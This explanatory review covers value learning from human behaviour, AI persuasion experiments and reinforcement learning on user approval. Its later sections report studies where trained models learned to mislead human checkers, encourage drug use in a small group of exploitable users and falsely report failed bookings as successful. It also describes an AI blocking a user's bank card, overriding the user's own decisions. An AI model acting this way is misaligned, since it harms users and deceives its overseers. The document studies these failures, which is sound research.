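Everyone sometimes acts against their own interests, so an AI that learns what people want from what they do needs a *mistake model*, an assumption about how a person's behaviour departs from what they value. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still loses sleep and misses the deadline. Most of us would say that the student underestimated the work. A system whose mistake model assumed short-sightedness might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

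Watching the student write more papers can show which explanation is right only if the explanations predict different behaviour, and some never do.

### One behaviour, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. It turns R into a *policy*, π, which lists what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π.

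An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer that knows all of π, and so can predict every action, can't work out R from it. For any reward function, some planner combines with it to give the observed behaviour. They prove this with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

Take someone who places a bet every time they pass a casino. At least three pairs fit:

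- **A rational planner with reward R.** The person likes betting and does what they like.
- **An anti-rational planner with reward −R.** The person dislikes betting and always does what they like least.
- **A fixed habit with no reward.** The person doesn't care about anything and bets by reflex.

The second pair produces the same behaviour because its two minus signs cancel. The planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A helpful AI would take the person to the casino if it believed the first explanation and keep them away if it believed the second. More believable explanations, such as that the person wants to save money but can't resist gambling, fit the behaviour equally well.

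Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. One is harmless, because doubling every score in a reward function doesn't change which action is best. Watching a rational person in enough different environments can resolve others. But if the person may be irrational, extra environments don't necessarily help. The AI can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half as bad as the worst possible.

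### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the same preference would help here. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Applying the planner to the reward function gives π in one short step, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The silly pairs come close to this minimum because they add very little to that description. For the fixed habit, the program stores π and sets every reward to zero. For a perfectly rational person, it stores π and gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

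A sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that π takes 1,000,000 bits to describe. The habit might take 1,000,100 bits and the sensible explanation 1,050,000. A system that strictly prefers shorter programs will choose the habit.

The claim that sensible explanations are longer is plausible but unproven. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would need details like this for every bias. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name. But even if the conjecture is false, a reward function and its opposite are about equally simple,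 because reversing both signs takes very little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. It can't learn these by observing behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree.

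Information about how someone reaches a decision can also help a system tell mistakes from values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and stays in, although Bob is betting with great confidence. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. These motives are opposites in this hand, but staying in fits both. If we could see that her decision used only the cards, we would know she was after the money. But we would first have to know which part of her thinking represented the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

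### A gambler and a minus sign

In practice, most value learners assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 0, they choose at random. If it is large, they nearly always take the best option, and if it is negative, they favour worse ones. For someone choosing between gambling and staying at home, the formula becomes:

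P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

Here the gap is the value of gambling minus the value of staying at home. Suppose the person gambles on 73% of evenings, so β × gap is about 1. If β is 1, the gap is about 1, and the person prefers gambling. If β is −1, the gap is about −1, and they would rather be at home. If β is 0.1, the gap is about 10, so their preference for gambling is ten times as strong as in the first case.

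More data doesn't settle which of these is true. After 100 evenings, the observer can be fairly confident that the long-run rate is between 64% and 82%. After 10,000, the range narrows to between 72% and 74%. The observer now knows β × gap very precisely but still doesn't know whether β is positive.

Researchers normally assume that β is positive, meaning that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues fitted to people's choices between summaries, for example, uses the same formula with β set to 1. The assumption is reasonable for most choices, since people who hate coffee rarely order it. But someone may choose sensibly about food, friends and work and still usually make the worse choice when they have a chance to gamble. A system that uses one positive β for everything will infer that they enjoy gambling.

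### When the mistake model is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard mistake models can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. If the noisy-choice model has the wrong value of β but the right sign, the system still ranks every course of action correctly. It can also identify the best course of action for people who don't follow the formula, as long as they take the best action in each situation more often than any other. A gambler who would be better off at home but gambles on most evenings breaks this condition. The simpler assumption that people always choose the best option tolerates no errors.

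None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how actions lead to results, or about how much less people value later rewards. Suppose someone takes £100 now instead of £150 in a year. If they value money a year away at half its face value, the £150 is worth only £75 to them and the choice makes sense. A system that assumes a discount of 10% will value it at £135 and look for another motive. But Skalse and Abate set a strict test, because the system had to identify exactly the best actions. They expected small errors in these assumptions to give roughly the right answer, but didn't prove it.

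Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's mistakes can produce a very large error in the inferred values. But to get this result, they had to alter the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the system observed, which is unlikely to occur by chance.

Their second result is more encouraging. Under a smoothness condition, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the mistake model. Roughly, the condition requires that if you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes you switch to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfied this condition in their experiments, though they also found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

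Hong and colleagues then collected games of Lunar Lander from 10 people, who had to steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer where the pad was. As the researchers made its model of the players more accurate, its estimate improved steadily.

This is good evidence that an imperfect mistake model can be useful, but the task was much easier than learning someone's values. The unknown "value" was a single number, and the researchers knew the right answer. They also assumed that only one reward function would fit the data best, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Without that assumption, a system could get better and better at predicting what a gambler does each evening and still infer the opposite of what the gambler values.

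An apparent mistake may also reflect a value that the system can't represent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the features a system considers inevitably miss some of what people care about. A system that records only money won and lost can't discover that a gambler goes to the casino to see friends. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function can represent human values at all, partly because some values have no common scale.

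### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn a model of people's mistakes instead of relying on the researchers' guess. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids towards rewards. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted. Half also chose their moves partly at random. The system inferred what each simulated person wanted, and the researchers measured how much of the possible reward someone would earn by planning perfectly based on that inference.

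| How the system handled mistakes | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people always choose the best action | 67% |
| Assumed noisy choice | 80% |
| Learned from some tasks where it knew what people wanted | 90% |
| Learned, starting from the assumption that people are rational | 85–86% |
| Learned with no starting assumption | −4% to 3% |

The range in the last row comes from two training procedures, and the better one still earned almost nothing. Yet it was the best at predicting what people would do when the researchers moved the walls. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the next-best method. It had learned to predict behaviour well without learning what people wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

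The other learning methods did better because the researchers either told the system what some of the people wanted or had it start by assuming that people are roughly rational. Learning also reduced the reward, because the neural network imitated people's planning inexactly. When the person was perfectly rational, the system earned 98% of the possible reward with an exact planner and about 87% with the learned versions.

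Later work has greatly reduced this drawback. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the mistake model and trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known. The method came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' test. It also worked on simulated robot tasks, even when the demonstrations were very poor.

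But someone has to provide the right answers for the training examples, and nobody has a list of people's true values to train on. The people the system meets later must also behave like those in the examples, and they don't in the unfamiliar situations that worry Dai.

Some mistakes are easier to learn from because they disappear with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out which films they like. If the person's choices improve until their average loss per choice approaches zero, a system can learn which option is best for them. It can't always learn how much they prefer it, because someone who has settled on thrillers gives little evidence about how they rate comedies. If the person keeps choosing with some randomness while their estimates improve, the system can also learn how strong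 their preferences are.

These results require the person to have a fixed reward function and to act more in line with it over time. They don't cover values that change, or a gambler who makes the same mistake for 20 years. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that β is not negative.

A bias can even help a system learn what a person values, if the system accounts for it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a dangerous hole can keep away from it or risk falling in to reach one of two rewards. A rational person keeps away whichever reward they prefer, so the system can't learn their preference from the choice. An overoptimistic person goes for the reward they prefer, so the system can infer which one it is. A system that didn't account for the optimism might infer instead that the person wasn't afraid of falling.

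### What language models have learned from text

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem matters in practice. He gave the example of a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. In principle, Kasparov might have been trying to lose and won by mistake, but it would be ridiculous to believe that.

Armstrong agreed in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, pointing out that we reject the explanation because of what we know about the situation. Kasparov was playing in public with $700,000 at stake. If he were playing his young daughter for Monopoly money, we might well believe he wasn't trying his hardest. An AI doesn't get this knowledge just by watching the moves, but a language model can get it from text, where people constantly describe what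 others want and what mistakes they make.

The theorem still holds, because the model brings in assumptions from elsewhere. Speech is behaviour too, and an anti-rational person could say "I wish I could stop gambling" while meaning the opposite. We normally take the remark as sincere, and a model trained on human writing learns to do the same. This makes an AI much less likely to adopt the absurd explanations. If a child asks for directions to the farm where the family dog has gone to live, a current model can guess that the parents meant the dog had died, and suggest that the child ask them.

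In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones fairly well. He thought it was on the way to doing this about as well as people can. Much stronger models have appeared since, which strengthens his case for everyday judgements. One reader thought the ensuing dispute arose partly because "human values" can mean either what people say when asked or what they would conclude after much better reflection. A model can learn the first from text. Dai's problem concerns cases where the two differ, and in those cases judging as well as people do is not enough.

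Text also contains conflicting views about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Writers will disagree about whether a gambler who loses £5 a week has a cheap hobby or a vice. The model can describe both views, but an assistant that manages the gambler's money has to act on one of them. It could ask the gambler, but people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

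A model may also favour one culture's view without anyone choosing it. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* examined how a 2021 version of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, summarised texts from different cultures. The model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. It had almost none of the later training that shapes today's assistants, so the example is weak evidence of how they behave. But such training still requires a choice between views of what is a mistake, and it gives developers and raters more influence over that choice.

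On some questions, people have no settled view for a model to learn. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that our moral intuitions give only a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Nearly everyone rejects killing all humans, but evolution gave us no intuitions about the moons of Jupiter. A similar case is Dai's question about deleting creatures that a computer could regenerate from a number. A language model will answer such questions fluently, but there may be no human consensus to check its answers against.

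The same post suggests that evolutionary psychology could provide a "theory of errors", which would predict when our intuitions fail because we are far from the conditions in which they evolved. This might help an AI recognise when to be cautious. It is less useful for deciding the right answer, since someone who uses contraception isn't necessarily making a mistake.

An AI's model of its user's mistakes also affects when it will stop deferring to them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is not fully rational, an AI that simply maximises their inferred reward can gain by taking over their decisions. If the AI believes a user's gambling is a mistake, it has a reason to block their bank card, and it may treat their complaints as part of the same mistake.

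## How far AI can change what people believe and want

An AI that misreads its user's mistakes can do harm by accident. Dai also worried that AI could cause mistakes by finding inputs that make a person's judgement fail. Researchers have since tested how easy this is, first with images and simple choices and then with chatbots that try to change people's minds.

### Adversarial examples for people

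*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (Dezfouli and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of Dai's analogy. The researchers trained an artificial adversary that steered people's choices in simple decision tasks, which supports Dai's suspicion that a machine can learn where human judgement is weak. But steering a person's choice doesn't necessarily change what they want.

Experiments on vision also show that images altered to fool a classifier can change what people think they see. To alter an image this way, an engineer calculates how each pixel should change to make a wrong label more likely, then changes all the pixels. When the changes are very slight, people usually see no difference. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who found the "perceptual wormholes" mentioned earlier, trained classifiers to resist such slight changes, then searched for larger ones that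 would still fool them. The altered images differed from the originals by up to 30 units, on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. People looked at each image for at most 0.8 seconds, and the changes altered what they thought it showed. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

So human vision copes well with noise but less well with changes found by deliberate search. The search worked on people because the extra training had made the classifiers respond to images more as people do. If the same is true of values, an AI that understood its user better would be better able both to help them and to find their weak points.

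Researchers disagree about how similarly people and machines respond to images designed to fool machines. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that such changes to images also shift people's judgements, but affect machines far more. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and machines, and it varied a lot from person to person. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for such details, agreement fell nearly to chance.

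Zhou and Firestone (2018) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can reliably predict how a machine will label such images, even ones that look like television static. That shows some similarity between how people and machines see these images, but people who can guess a machine's mistake may not make it themselves.

These experiments give only limited support to Dai's claim that attack is easier than defence. An attacker with a good model of human vision can find images that mislead people at a glance. But people who have less than a second to look don't have time to notice that something is strange and then slow down, which is the defence Shah relied on.

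### Beliefs, attitudes and values

Experiments on persuasion give people more time to think, but they measure different things. Suppose someone believes that a tax on sugary drinks reduces obesity, supports the tax, and cares about children's health. These are a factual belief, an attitude to a policy, and a value. An argument that the tax doesn't work could change the belief and the attitude without changing the value. Value corruption, as Dai describes it, requires a change in values.

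Most experiments on AI persuasion measure stated attitudes, usually by asking people before and after a conversation how much they agree with a policy. A few measure beliefs, or behaviour such as giving money. Behaviour is harder to fake, but it doesn't show whether the person's beliefs or values have changed.

A change of attitude can also be an improvement. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. Ratings of agreement don't show which of the two changed a person's mind.

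### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared people's opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

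Of the eight strategies the researchers tested, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Strategies based on psychological theory often did worse than that simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. These results suggest that the models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, rather than by finding each person's hidden weak spot.

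One part of the experiment did resemble the search that Dai feared. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. In a summariser, this kind of search exploits the reward model's errors, but here the researchers used the reward model to find replies that would persuade people.

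Choosing each reply from a dozen or so candidates made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, and raised a small one to about the level of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. It added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models. The search helped the attacker, but it found nothing that overwhelmed people's judgement. It was also shallow, because the candidates were few and all followed the same instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues thought a wider search would probably do better.

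More persuasive models were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

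The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Errors may become more common as a model produces more claims. This is still a problem for the defence, because a developer who trains a chatbot only to be persuasive may unintentionally get one that misleads people.

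### Debaters, canvassers and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The four experiments had 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

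AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters, who moved it by 8.3 points, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, who moved it by 6.9. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. In a separate comparison with 19,145 participants, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

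The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. But when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

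Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims they had heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This supports Dai's view that a person can't be expected to filter out bad arguments unaided. But the result with the slower AI suggests a defence that doesn't require judging the arguments. A user's own assistant could shorten and delay incoming messages, though the experiment didn't test this.

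In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI competed against canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised average donations by just under 7 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while the AI raised them by 21 pence, more than three times as much. AI persuasion can therefore change what people do as well as what they say, at least when little money is at stake.

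Much of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. When the participants in the charity experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any extra giving by those who had talked to the AI.

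More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% remained after a month. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a study of more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Six minutes with a chatbot that supported one candidate moved that candidate's opponents almost four points towards the candidate. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about a third of the effect in the United States lasted a month.

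Dai argued that people whose values had been corrupted would not want to undo the change, but most of these participants gradually returned to their earlier views without anyone trying to change their minds again. That is reassuring about a single conversation, though someone who talks to an AI every day may hear the same argument again before the first effect has worn off.

### Persuasion in everyday use

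In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated exposure directly. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view without saying that it was trying to persuade them. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

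Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On their more general measure, the open conversation had about ten times the effect (0.36 standard deviations against 0.034). They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

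This is the best evidence against the idea that an assistant can easily change its user's mind without the user noticing. But it covers only one policy, and the chatbot may have had little effect because it had to wait for the subject to come up and so had few chances to argue. The evidence is also less reassuring about Dai's example of a user who asks an AI for help with a moral question, since that user has chosen to have the open conversation.

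Political campaigns also struggle to get people to listen. One American firm sent over 3 million AI-written text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, and these led to about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If every message went to a different person, just over 1% of recipients had a conversation. Even if each conversation moved opinion by 10 points, the average effect across all recipients would be about 0.1 points.

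Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) argues that the persuasive power seen in experiments has not appeared in the real world at all. The US midterms are consistent with this. Campaigns and other groups spent over $187 million on advertisements made with AI, mostly for Republicans, but the Democrats won easily, as many polls had predicted. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* also reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles. However, we can't tell from the election result how much worse the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and conversations with AI may affect people differently from advertisements.

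An outside attacker therefore has to reach the target first, a problem Dai's argument leaves out. The company behind someone's regular assistant doesn't have this problem, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can help people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. For many of those theories, the chatbot could use decades of published evidence. Later experiments tested the method on theories that had just appeared about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

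The later experiments involved 1,514 American adults who believed such a theory. Some discussed it with the chatbot, some read a fact sheet, and the rest talked to an AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot could challenge the new theories too. It also admitted when there wasn't enough evidence to reach a conclusion. A chatbot can therefore start to counter a false claim before anyone has written a full rebuttal.

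In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested attack and defence in the same way, so the two can be compared. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against the theory |
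|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Neither promoting nor debunking a theory had a consistent advantage in changing beliefs. In the first experiment, people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. But belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of people when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

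Debunking did better in other ways. When a second conversation corrected the false claims the chatbot had made while promoting a theory, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also more careful in public than in private. The share who would post in support of their theory fell by about 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation, but rose by no more than 9 points after a conversation promoting it. This caution could slow the spread of false beliefs even if AI is equally good at creating and removing them.

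The model's training also made a large difference. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, mostly argued against conspiracy theories when instructed to promote them, so belief in them fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore give defenders an advantage, provided attackers have to use models with such training.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate weakened the attack by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. Armstrong's valet could do the same when he chose which family photographs to show the billionaire. Checking claims one by one won't catch this, because every claim may be true.

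Costello and colleagues found less of an imbalance than Dai's argument suggests, but their experiment left out the hardest part of the job for Dai's defender, which is protecting someone's values without an agreed list of right answers. The researchers already knew which side was right, since fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. The corrections also came immediately, from a system that had access to what the first chatbot had said.

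### Warning people in advance

Telling people that someone is trying to persuade them can protect them, and it doesn't require knowing the truth. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 political issues on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier experiments. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A label that only identified it as AI had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson beforehand also gave some protection.

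Labels also failed to make policy arguments less persuasive in a study of 1,601 Americans, according to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*. The arguments moved support by nearly 10 points whether they were labelled as the work of an AI, labelled as the work of a human expert or not labelled, even though more than 90% of those who saw a label believed it.

People may be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people talked with an AI about matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought it was a person. Those who knew argued back less and were persuaded more. Many saw little point in arguing with something whose opinion they couldn't change.

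Warnings are an easy defence, but someone has to give them. A manipulator won't announce its intentions, and the sincere AI in Dai's example, which overrates certain arguments, has no hidden intention to disclose. People who are warned also still don't know which arguments are bad, so they could resist good ones as well.

### Whether anyone's values have changed

These experiments measured beliefs, attitudes and small donations. None of them showed a lasting change in what someone cares about for its own sake. The researchers had told the AI to explain how much a donation to Save the Children could do, so people who gave more may have cared about children all along and learned that their money could help. They were no more generous months later, which also suggests that their values hadn't changed.

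Even research about values tends to measure something other than values. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 514 people talk to chatbots to test whether value-based arguments would influence them, but it asked for their opinion of government spending before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another experiment in which AI changed people's stance on a moral question. That is closer to what Dai had in mind, though people can also change their stance because they have learned something about the case.

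Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came closer to separating an attitude from a deeper commitment. AI messages changed people's views on policy, but had weaker and less consistent effects on "democratic reciprocity", roughly how fairly people are willing to treat their political opponents. Such commitments may be harder to change than opinions about policy, or the messages may have given people little reason to think differently about their opponents because they were about policy.

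AI may also be better at creating doubt than conviction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations intended to weaken people's political views made them less confident for up to 21 days, while conversations intended to strengthen their views had no detectable effect. If values respond the same way, AI could more easily make someone doubt their values than turn them into a zealot. That would be bad for people with sincere moral doubts, whom Dai already considered the most exposed. However, Costello and colleagues' participants did become more confident in theories they had been unsure about.

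Researchers could test for deeper changes by giving people corrections like the one those participants received. If someone keeps a new attitude after learning that the claims behind it were false, the conversation may have changed more than their beliefs about the facts. In the conspiracy experiments, the correction removed the whole effect. The test would be harder to run on a moral argument, because people would first have to agree on what was wrong with it.

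## What happens when AI is trained on users' approval

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to change people's minds. Dai also worried about AI that would exploit weaknesses in human judgement without anyone asking it to. Ordinary commercial training could cause this, because a chatbot that a company rewards for answers users like can learn to please them without doing them any good.

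### Why approval and benefit come apart

Developers want a chatbot to benefit its users, but benefit is much harder to measure than how often users click a thumbs-up button. Answers that get more clicks are usually more helpful, because people dislike answers that are rude, useless or obviously wrong. Reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that users approve of. Some of these answers help people more, but others tell people what they hoped to hear or hide a mistake. Training rewards both kinds equally because the reward depends only on clicks.

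Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between how good an answer is, how good it looks to a person with limited time, and how highly a reward model scores it. The summary about the landlord's fridge got a high score from the reward model but looked terrible to people, so they caught the error. A bad answer that looks good is more dangerous because the people checking it will approve it.

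Training on users' approval rewards flattery most where users' judgement is weakest. In an invented example, 98 out of 100 users approve of honest answers 70% of the time and flattering ones 50%. The other two approve of honest answers 30% of the time and flattering ones 90%.

| What the chatbot does | Average approvals per 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 69.2 |
| Flatters everyone | 50.8 |
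| Flatters only the two users who reward it | 70.4 |

Training on approval therefore favours a chatbot that is honest with nearly everyone and flatters two people. The company would see average satisfaction rise by about one point and have little reason to investigate. The chatbot needs some clue to who those two users are, but it doesn't need any ill will towards them.

### More convincing but no more correct

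Wen and colleagues tested whether training widens the gap between how good answers look and how good they are. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results, with more pay for correct judgements. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

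After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly any more accurate. People also accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted approval, based on careful judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
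| Questions | Predicted approval, based on the public's choices between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Most of them made more errors than before (71% to 90%, depending on the task). When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

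The result for programs is the least surprising, because the researchers designed that reward to imitate a shortcut their judges took. The result based on the public's choices is more relevant to commercial chatbots. The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, but few users spend even three minutes checking an answer.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detection method that had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on their own programming model. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises by accident.

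### Training that singles out vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of training a model on approval from users it can tell apart. The researchers started with a small model that already had safety training and used other language models to simulate the users. These users talked about personal problems such as drug use, tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, asked whether to try something harmful, or discussed politics. In each round, the researchers retrained the model on the conversations the users had rated best and worst.

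When all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users' drug use and told customers that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made only 2% of the users with personal problems exploitable. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in that 2% while still giving everyone else sensible advice, much as in the invented example.

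The model could identify these users from background information suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the effect also appeared when the background information left out this obvious clue. The model scored about the same as before training on public tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests didn't contain the clues that triggered the harmful advice.

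Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's test scores, making it look safer than it was. Using another AI to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but users still penalised it for bad news, so it began talking them out of booking at all.

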